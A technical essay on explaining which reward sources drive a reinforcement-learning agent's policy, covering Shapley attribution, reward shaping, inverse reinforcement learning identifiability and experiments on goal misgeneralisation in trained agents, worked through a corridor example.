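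Simulated runs can't replace removal tests, because each removal may require a policy that nobody has computed yet. For Shapley values with replanning, one can sample the orders in which sources join instead of trying every combination. When the credit is for a choice, each source changes the outcome by between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1, so the formula requires four times as many samples. With 20 sources, the same accuracy takes 5,348 random orders of 20 solutions each, or about 107,000 solutions, compared with 1,048,576 for every combination. With 10 sources, sampling takes nearly 48,000 solutions, so it is faster to solve all 1,024 combinations.

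### Planning with only a simulator

If there is no policy to follow, we have to use the simulator to help find one, as in sparse sampling, the tree search of Kearns and colleagues. Its running time grows with (b × C)ᴴ, where b is the number of actions, C is the number of samples of each action at every node, and H is the depth in steps.

The formulas for C and H guarantee a policy within a chosen distance of optimal and don't depend on the number of states, but they give huge values. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), the tree must be 79 steps deep, with about 55 billion samples for each action at every node, which puts the bound on the running time at around 10⁸⁷².

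Kearns and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the running time. Drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces it to about its square root. Merging nodes that represent the same state at the same depth can reduce it far more, because each level then has at most one node per reachable state. With merging, a tree 52 steps deep for the corridor needs at most 9 × 52 = 468 nodes instead of 4.5 quadrillion.

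The proof that exponential growth is unavoidable in general uses a tree in which each state has two actions, each leading to a different new state. One randomly chosen leaf, H steps from the root, gives a reward. A planner that can only query a simulator needs on the order of 2ᴴ queries to find that leaf.

The proof assumes that the planner isn't given the reward's location. If it were given the location of the leaf, it could trace the path back to the start in H steps. Someone asking which source drives a policy often already has a list of the sources and their locations, which is the information the peak algorithms use. In a maze or a random process, finding good routes to the listed sources can still take a lot of computation.

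Sparse sampling could also split its estimate by reward source without extra samples. The program would store one estimate per source at every node, choose the action with the highest total, and pass that action's separate estimates up the tree. But the guarantee covers only the total value, so when two actions have nearly equal values, the separate estimates may come from the suboptimal one.

### Reusing visit counts when rewards change

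When the rewards change often but the layout doesn't, it can pay to store the visit counts. This is the idea behind successor features, which, as Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, explain, split a value function into expected features and reward weights. In the corridor, each source has one feature, which is 1 in the source's cell and 0 elsewhere. The successor features of a state and first action are then the discounted visit counts N_c(s, a), and

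Q(s, a) = Σ w_c × N_c(s, a), summing over all sources c,

where w_c is the reward per visit. New rewards need only a new weighted sum.

If C's reward fell from 2 to 1, for example, a few multiplications with the stored counts for cell 3 would show that the agent should now go left.

Like the formula for switching thresholds, the stored counts assume that the agent follows the old policy after the first step, which can give the wrong action. Suppose B's reward fell to zero. In cell 4, the counts would give 1.80 for going right and 1.46 for going left, because under the old policy an agent that steps left turns back in cell 3. The agent should instead go left all the way to A, which is worth 34.53. Storing counts for a second policy that heads for A would fix this, because the agent could then choose the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This method works only if a suitable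 policy is stored, and each policy requires k numbers for every state and action.

Even when the stored counts give the right action, they can give the wrong attribution. If C's reward rose to 20, choosing the best move in each cell from the old counts would make the agent step on and off cell 5 forever. This policy is optimal and has a value of 85.26 from cell 3. The stored counts for cell 3 would still give a value of 53.49, with 37.29 of it from B, which the agent would no longer visit. A new attribution therefore requires evaluating the new policy.

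Successor features also require the reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features. A bonus for collecting both A and B, for instance, would need its own feature and a state that records what the agent has already collected. Forward-backward representations avoid choosing the features in advance. They learn from broad data without rewards how often the agent will occupy different states, and can then be applied to a new reward after training.

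Nauman and colleagues train a single agent for many versions of the reward. They store the reward components of each step, recombine them with different weights during training, and give the agent the current weights as input. The main aim is faster learning of the original task, but the trained agent can also adjust its behaviour to new weights without further training. This suggests a way to test the removal of a component without retraining, by setting its weight to zero and observing how the agent behaves. The result would need checking, because when they varied the weights of a single task's reward, the multipliers ranged only from a quarter to four, so an agent trained this way has no experience with a weight of zero.

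### Problems with linear equations

In a class of problems that Emanuel Todorov described in 2009, a goal's share of the credit equals both the derivative of the value with respect to that goal's reward and the probability of ending at that goal. If the agent does nothing, the state moves at random from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s). The agent can change these probabilities to u(s′ | s) at a cost of Σ u log(u/p), which measures how far u departs from p. Each state may also have a cost q(s). There is no discounting, and the process ends at the first goal g it reaches, which gives a reward of R_g.

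The optimal value is then

V(s) = max over u of ( −q(s) + Σ u(s′ | s) [ V(s′) − log( u(s′ | s)/p(s′ | s) ) ] ).

The best choice of u is proportional to p(s′ | s) × exp(V(s′)). Substituting this choice and writing z for exp(V) turns the equation into

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′), with z(g) = exp(R_g) at each goal.

The maximum has disappeared and the equation is linear in z, so the goals contribute separately:

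z(s) = Σ h_g(s) exp(R_g), summing over all goals g.

Here h_g is the solution when z is 1 at goal g and 0 at every other goal, so it doesn't depend on the rewards. The three quantities agree for the following reasons:

1. The share of z(s) that comes from goal g is h_g(s) exp(R_g)/z(s).
2. Since V is the logarithm of z, differentiating it with respect to R_g gives the same expression.
3. The optimal policy moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s) exp(−q(s)) z(s′)/z(s). When one multiplies these probabilities along a path from s to g, every z in between cancels, leaving exp(R_g)/z(s) times the product of the p and exp(−q) terms. Adding up all the paths that end at g turns those products into h_g(s), which gives the same expression again.

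Suppose the corridor worked like this, with a random walk as the drift, no penalties in the cells, no source C, and the process ending at A or B. From cell 3, the values of h are the probabilities that the walk reaches each source first, which are 5/8 for A and 3/8 for B. Then z = 0.625 × e¹⁰ + 0.375 × e¹², so B gets 82 per cent of the credit and A 18 per cent, and the agent ends at B 82 per cent of the time. The value is log z = 11.22, which is the expected reward of 11.63 minus a penalty of 0.41 for steering away from the random walk.

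Finding h requires solving one linear system per goal, all with the same matrix, but no search over policies. After that, replanning takes almost no computation. For example, if the agent could no longer use B, its value would be log(0.625 × e¹⁰) = 9.53. Shapley values still involve 2ᵏ combinations, but evaluating each one now takes a short sum instead of solving the problem again.

The derivative equals the probability of ending at a goal in other problems too. An agent can visit a terminal goal at most once, so the expected number of visits is a probability. But the separate contributions to z depend on the special form of the costs. The ordinary corridor lacks this form because its agent chooses between two fixed moves, and the choice itself has no cost.

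### Goals that compete for a single visit

Shapley values with replanning also take little computation when the agent can reach only one of the goals, whichever it chooses, and no goal blocks the way to another. The agent goes to the best available goal, so the value of any combination of goals is the largest value among them. The Shapley values can then be found by sorting the goals by value.

Three goals, for example, might be worth 3, 6 and 8 from the start state after discounting. Any of the three could supply the first 3 points, so each gets 1. Only the two larger goals could supply the next 3 points, so those two get 1.5 each. Only the largest goal could supply the last 2 points, so it gets both. The credits are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8.

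In general, sort the values so that v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₖ and let v₀ = 0. The credit of goal i is

φᵢ = Σ (vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁)/(k − j + 1), summing over j from 1 to i.

The rule follows from the conditions that define the Shapley value. The largest value in a combination of goals is the sum of the slices that at least one of those goals can supply. The goals that can supply a slice are interchangeable, so they share it equally, and the other goals get none of it. The Shapley value is additive, so a goal's total credit is the sum of its shares. Economists call this the airport game because the same rule divides the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths.

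For 20 goals, this means computing 20 values and sorting them instead of computing a million solutions. On an open grid, each value is γᵈ × r. If moves also have positive or negative rewards, one search per goal finds the value in time proportional to n × m. An algorithm by Karczmarz finds the values for every pair of start and goal in time that grows with about n^2.25 when each state has only a few moves, compared with n³ for repeated searches.

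In the version of the corridor where the first reward ends the process, A is worth 6.56 from cell 4, and B is worth 7.87 if C is not in the way. Sorting these values gives credits of 3.28 for A and 4.59 for B. Adding C makes B worthless, so the formula no longer applies. The formula also fails in the original corridor, where the agent can collect C and go on to B, so the two together are worth more than either alone.

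The rule can also fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent finds a goal worth 8 closed half the time, and can then go on to another worth 6 with no loss from the delay. The first goal alone is worth 4 and the second 6, but together they are worth 7, because the agent can try the first and fall back on the second. The correct credits are 2.5 and 4.5, whereas sorting would give 2 and 4.

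## Why a policy does not determine its reward sources

All the methods so far start from known rewards and identify which of them explain a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has the reverse problem of finding the rewards that could have produced it. This problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, usually has many solutions.

Suppose an observer sees the agent in the corridor go left from cells 1 and 2 and right from cells 3 to 7. The observer knows the layout and the discount factor, but not the reward in any cell. If every cell had zero reward, these moves would be optimal, because every policy would be. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of further observation can rule out the possibility that all the rewards are zero.

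The moves would also stay the same if every reward were ten times as large, or if every cell's reward were 12 points lower. In the second case B's cell would give no reward and all the others would carry penalties, so the agent could be avoiding losses instead of seeking gains. Amin and Singh treat these as differences in units and baseline reward, and remove them by subtracting the smallest reward from every reward and dividing the results by the range. This gives 0.83 for A, 1 for B, 0.17 for C and 0 elsewhere.

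Other alternatives differ in more than units. If A gave a reward of 10, B gave 13 and cell 5 gave nothing, the agent would still make the same move in every cell. From cell 3, going right would be worth 40.40 and going left 38.37. The observer therefore can't tell that C exists, although removing C from the original corridor reverses the decision in cell 3. The Ng–Russell inequality describes all alternatives of this kind, as long as rewards depend only on the state.

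### Potential-based shaping

Work on speeding up learning provides a larger family of alternatives. Designers often add extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Similarly, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle in 1998 for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, it drove in circles around its starting point.

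Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that, whatever the potential, the process with the added rewards has exactly the same optimal policies as the original. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove it by adding up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on:

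1. The discounted shaping rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on.
2. The positive part of each one cancels the negative part of the next, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).
3. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).
4. Averaging over paths gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is still the best.

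Subtracting 12 points from every cell of the corridor is a simple case. The potential is 120 everywhere, so the reward in each cell changes by 0.9 × 120 − 120 = −12.

*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of addition is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities. Other additions may still be harmless in a particular process. For example, raising A's reward to 10.1 changes no move in the corridor.

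### The value function as the potential

Now let the potential be the optimal value function V itself. In the corridor, where moves are deterministic, the new reward for an action is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This difference is the action's advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the rewards in the corridor become:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
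|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move that pays 0 | left | left | right | right | right | right | right |
| Reward for the other move | −9.00 | −7.61 | −0.55 | −8.22 | −7.13 | −7.92 | −10.80 |

The forced moves in cells 0 and 8 also give zero reward. The optimal policy is the same as before, but every state now has a value of zero and the agent never collects any reward. It goes right from cell 3 because going left would bring a penalty of 0.55, and it continues to cell 8 because turning back would bring a larger one. Under these rewards, the policy is optimal only because it avoids penalties, and A, B and C play no part.

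If the potential were the exact V, the agent would not need to plan, since the best action would always be the one with the highest immediate reward. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy and that an estimate of V is therefore a good choice of potential. The exact V is known only once the problem has been solved.

Shaping does not change the total advantage of one action over another. In cell 3, right beats left by 0.55 under both sets of rewards. But this margin comes from A, B and C under the original rewards, and entirely from a single penalty under the new ones.

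Keeping the shaping reward as a separate, fourth source preserves the original division. By the proof above, that source contributes −Φ(s) to every action in state s, so it cancels when actions are compared, and the differences for A, B and C do not change. The division is lost when only the total reward is known, or when someone splits the total in a new way.

This cancellation can also be used to check an explanation. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards were the main reasons for firing the engine. A purely potential-based reward with the agent's own discount factor could not have been a reason for firing it, so either the shaping affected the optimal policy or the component values were inaccurate.

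The penalties in the table depend on the move as well as the cell. Requiring each cell to give a fixed reward, as in the original corridor, rules them out but still doesn't settle which source matters most. Each step takes the agent between an even-numbered cell and an odd-numbered one. Suppose every even cell gave 9 points less and every odd cell gave 10 points more. This is shaping with a potential of 0 in even cells and −10 in odd ones, so the policy stays the same. But A would now give 1 point, B would give 3, and C would give 12, the most of any cell. For an agent going right from cell 3, the largest received value would come from cell 7, which originally gave nothing.

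### The reward as the designer wrote it

One could argue that the description with 10, 12 and 2 is the right one because the designer wrote those numbers. This is reasonable when the numbers refer to something outside the model. For example, the shop that Tan and Hartman studied paid a fixed cost for each order, and that cost appeared on a bill whether or not another reward function would have led to the same orders.

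The original description also helps predict what the agent will do if its surroundings change. If the agent were allowed to stand still, the original rewards would lead it from cell 3 to A, where it would stay. This is worth 72.90, against 72.48 for collecting C and staying at B. With the altered cell rewards, it would stay in cell 3 and collect 10 points at every step. (The shaping theorem still holds in the new layout, but only if the shaping reward is recalculated for the new moves.) *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* relates this to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of models based on past behaviour. People adapt their decision rules when economic policy changes, so predicting their response requires knowing what they want.

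The reply is weaker when the designer chose the numbers to get a certain behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, work on robots mostly uses ordinary shaping rewards, which can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. The written reward then mixes the goal with training aids, and one term may get a large share only because of how the designer tuned it. In tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly but were much less sensitive to their scaling.

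Even a record of the agent's training may not reveal the reward sources. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. The same guidance can therefore come from the reward or from the agent's initial Q-values.

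The designer's reward is special because of what we know about the designer and the surroundings. Someone who has only the policy can't use that knowledge.

### What can be recovered from behaviour

Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how much an optimal policy reveals, assuming that it uses every optimal action where several tie. To construct a reward function that fits it, choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state. Then set the rewards so that

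expected reward + γ × expected Ψ of the next state

equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is smaller, by any amount, for every other action. Every reward function that fits the policy has this form.

The corridor has 16 possible moves, including the two forced ones. The observer can choose any nine state values and any positive shortfalls for the seven wrong moves. That gives as many free choices as there are rewards, so the policy fixes none of the rewards and shows only which moves fall short. Potential-based shaping accounts for the freedom in the nine values. The seven shortfalls can also vary. For example, a penalty of 1 for every wrong move would explain the policy, but it would not show that the decision in cell 3 is close.

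An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than an optimal agent does, if it makes worse mistakes less often. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions by a softmax over the optimal Q-values. Its log-odds equal the margins divided by the temperature T, so an observer who knows T can recover all seven margins, but not the nine state values. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the expected reward of each action up to potential-based shaping, and so does a soft policy that maximises reward plus entropy.

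Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already given a formula for the soft policies in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Economists also study how to infer preferences from choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with an early version of the result in 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to processes with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps.

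Many methods still return a single reward function by choosing v according to some rule. Setting v to zero leaves T log π(a | s), which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses to represent all the rewards that fit. This is the original reward shaped by its own value function, so it has the same fault as the table of penalties. In the corridor it would give −0.46 for going right from cell 3 and −1.00 for going left, which doesn't reveal A, B or C. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods make a similar assumption without stating it, and so treat the agent as if only its next reward affected its choices.

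With better assumptions, an observer can recover the sources. If each cell has a fixed reward, the soft policy determines all nine rewards up to one constant added to every even cell and another added to every odd cell. If the observer also assumes that as many cells as possible have zero reward, both constants must be zero. This gives the original rewards of 10 in cell 0, 12 in cell 8 and 2 in cell 5. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies similar assumptions, sparsity and low rank, for rewards that may change over time.

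The method also needs accurate probabilities for rare actions. At T = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent in cell 7 turns back about once in 49,000 visits, so an observer would need a very long record to measure that margin. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds the same difficulty in games with several agents, where the error bound for recovering the exact reward grows as the least likely action becomes rarer.

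### More than one environment

Watching the same agent in a second environment can narrow the possible rewards, because the true reward has to fit the agent's moves in both. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 12 at B, 2 at C and 0 in the empty cells, and wants to find the reward at A. If the agent has to keep moving, the observer can infer from its policy that A's reward is between 8.22 and 10.14. If the observer also sees the agent go left from cell 3 when it is allowed to stand still, A's reward must be at least 9.94, which reduces the width of the range from 1.92 to 0.20.

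Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state, and let the observer choose the environments. An observer who can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward to any precision, up to scale and an additive constant, and the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

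For agents with soft policies, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. A single policy mixes the reward for an action with the value of the states that action leads to. Changing the discount factor changes the weight of later rewards but not the immediate one, which helps separate the two. This result requires the two processes to differ in a suitable way, and the corridor doesn't meet that condition. Two discount factors reduce its nine unknown numbers to two, again one for the even cells and one for the odd cells, because the agent still alternates between even and odd cells.

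They find the same obstacle when the agent has a fixed number of steps and the observer sees how its policy changes as the end approaches. The obstacle would disappear if the agent could stand still in cell 3. Every other cell is at most five steps away, so by their result a horizon of six steps would be enough to find the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end.

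The choice of environments matters as much as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited ideal feedback leaves some ambiguity if the possible paths in an environment don't vary in every respect that affects the reward. In one of its examples with two environments, a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

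Skalse and colleagues show how badly such a transfer can fail when rewards may depend on the next state. A policy in the current corridor gives no information about the reward for stepping directly from cell 3 to cell 8. If someone later built a door between the two cells, a learned reward could assign any value to using it.

An observer could also gather evidence by asking a person to compare short stretches of behaviour, such as a step from cell 5 and a step from cell 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible step exactly. Error-free comparisons provide less information, because they show which stretch is better but not by how much.

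### Agents that plan badly

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. An observer who is wrong about this can infer the wrong reward even from perfect data. In the corridor, an agent that plans only 20 steps ahead goes left from cell 3. An observer who knew A's and B's rewards but assumed unlimited planning would conclude that C's reward is less than 1.33, when it is actually 2.

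Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both the agent's reward and its "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Any reward then fits any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The corridor agent might get no reward from any cell and move by habit. It might get a point for each move it makes and never look ahead. Or it might dislike A, B and C and always choose the worst plan for its own preferences.

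Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. An agent that plans well behaves exactly the same in every layout as an agent with the opposite preferences that always chooses the worst plan by those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. A planner and a reward together produce the policy, so describing them can't take a much shorter program than describing the policy alone. The habit explanation takes little more to describe than the policy, so it is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be longer, and reversing the signs of both its reward and its planner adds almost nothing to its length.

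The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. It shows that the observer must make assumptions about what the agent wants or how it goes wrong, but not that inferring goals is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and note that people must share some of them because people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

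Recent work makes such assumptions explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* combines several imperfect agents and assumes it is known how far each one falls short of optimal. Adding more agents can shrink the set of rewards that fit but never enlarge it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the agent improves over time as it learns, and proves guarantees and impossibility results for inferring its reward.

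In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They doubt that anyone can remove all the ambiguity or all the errors in such assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

An observer may not need to identify a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the evidence and choose the option that does best under the worst case among them. This helps only if the set of rewards is fairly small. When the planner is completely unknown, the set contains every reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy the observer chooses could then incur at least half of the largest possible loss.

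## What these explanations show about a learned agent

A designer who wrote the reward function doesn't have to infer it from behaviour, and may reason about a trained agent as follows:

1. I trained the agent on the reward R.
2. Source X drives the optimal policy for R.
3. Therefore the agent pursues X.

The methods described so far can establish the second line. The conclusion also requires that training produced an optimal policy for R, and that the agent is responding to X itself, so that it would still go after X if X were somewhere new. Either premise can be false even when the agent scores almost perfectly in training.

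Few researchers have directly studied what a learned agent is optimising. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the combined papers from three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning by what they explain. It counts 105 papers on why an agent took a particular action, 192 on its policy as a whole, and three on what the agent is optimising.

### Where the inference breaks

The two routes from cell 3 of the corridor are so close in value that a training run stopped within 2 per cent of the optimum can settle on either. On the left route, the agent would never visit B or C, the reward sources that drive the optimal policy.

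An agent can also act optimally in training for another reason. Suppose every training run starts in cell 3, and the agent learns to move right whenever it can. It walks to cell 8, turns back because it has to, and steps right again. This is the optimal path, but neither B nor C affects what this agent does.

Starting some runs elsewhere would expose the habit but might not remove it. From cell 2 the agent should go left, and going right reduces its reward by 7.61. If one run in a hundred started there, the habit would reduce the average reward per run by 0.076, or 0.2 per cent, which might be too small a loss for training ever to correct.

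### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second failure. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin is the only reward, so any method in the earlier sections would attribute all the value to it. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

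Two mazes gave similar results. In one, the agent had always found cheese in the top right corner during training, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. In the other, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). The training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line.

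A fourth agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good plan. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

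Success rates in such tests need a baseline, because an agent running to the end of a level touches some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of randomised levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from any attempt to reach the coin.

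Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent can follow different substitutes for the goal. The critic in their actor-critic CoinRun agent gave high value estimates near the wall at the end of the level, with no discernible effect from the coin's presence. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right every time it reached the wall (n = 114), although the critic's estimate was highest just before that point.

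This matters for reward decomposition because in an actor-critic agent the component values come from the critic. A chart of those values would describe the critic accurately but could still mislead someone about where the agent would go next.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner.

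The agent chose the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. A simple statistical model predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The network therefore seems to pursue both targets, depending on the layout. The straight-line distance from the fork improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. That is hard to reconcile with an optimal policy for any fixed rewards on the cheese and the corner, because discounting depends on the number of steps walked, not on straight-line distance.

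In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

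Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. The CoinRun agent may be different, because *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin at all.

### How rare the telling cases can be

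The corridor calculation with one run in a hundred has a general form. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare the true goal with a proxy, a different goal that usually requires the same behaviour. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal in that level.

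Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

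With ordinary training, agents in two of three grid worlds pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had largely fixed the problem, so a share that is safe in one environment can't be assumed safe in another.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows a proxy goal has high regret in levels where pursuing the proxy fails to achieve the true goal, so training selects those levels more often. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the optimum on the true goal, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later. The proof requires the reward signal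 to be correct even in the rare levels.

The most flexible version of this training, using exact regret, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level. When regret was estimated from experience instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests.

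### What earlier training leaves behind

An agent's behaviour may reflect rewards from earlier training runs as well as the final one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

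The preferences were surprisingly orderly, given that the agents had never had to choose between objects during training. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite with the yellow gem, so neither result reliably predicts what a new agent will prefer. The agents also remained attracted to features of the first object after the second round of training.

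Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum over its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. A simplified version, in which all features count equally and the fixed level is 1, shows the consequences:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
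|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 because the agent already values red. Training splits the remaining 0.5 between red and ring. Afterwards, the agent prefers a red cross to the red ring it just trained on, although the declared reward in the second stage was only for the ring. Training in the opposite order would reverse the preference.

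The full model gives features different weights and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects present. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order effects like the one in the table account for only a small part of the variation. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, with only one training run for each sequence of goals.

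### Testing a trained agent by changing its sources

These experiments suggest a way to check whether an explanation of the optimal policy also applies to the agent:

1. Compute from the declared reward where the optimal action should switch, using the thresholds described earlier.
2. List other rules that would have produced the same behaviour in training, and look for changes to the environment on which their predictions differ.
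3. Move, remove or resize a source without training the agent any further, and record what it does over many runs.
4. Compare the results with the predictions, and with how often an agent that ignored the source would have behaved the same way by chance.

The agent must be able to observe the change. An agent that sees only its cell number will go right from cell 3 whatever the reward at A, because its observations stay the same. Moving a visible coin avoids this problem. Testing the size of a reward requires an agent that can see the sizes and has trained on corridors in which they varied.

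Suppose the corridor agent is of this kind. The table gives its predicted first move from cell 3 under four accounts that all fit its behaviour in the original corridor. The second account uses the alternative rewards from the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, in which B is worth 13 and C is worth 0.

| Change | Optimises the declared reward | Values B at 13, ignores C | Goes wherever B is | Always heads right |
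|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right | right |
| Swap A and B | left | left | left | right |
| Raise A to 11 | left | left | right | right |
| Move C to cell 2 | left | right | right | right |

Each change rules out one more account. An agent that goes left in all three tests fits only the first column.

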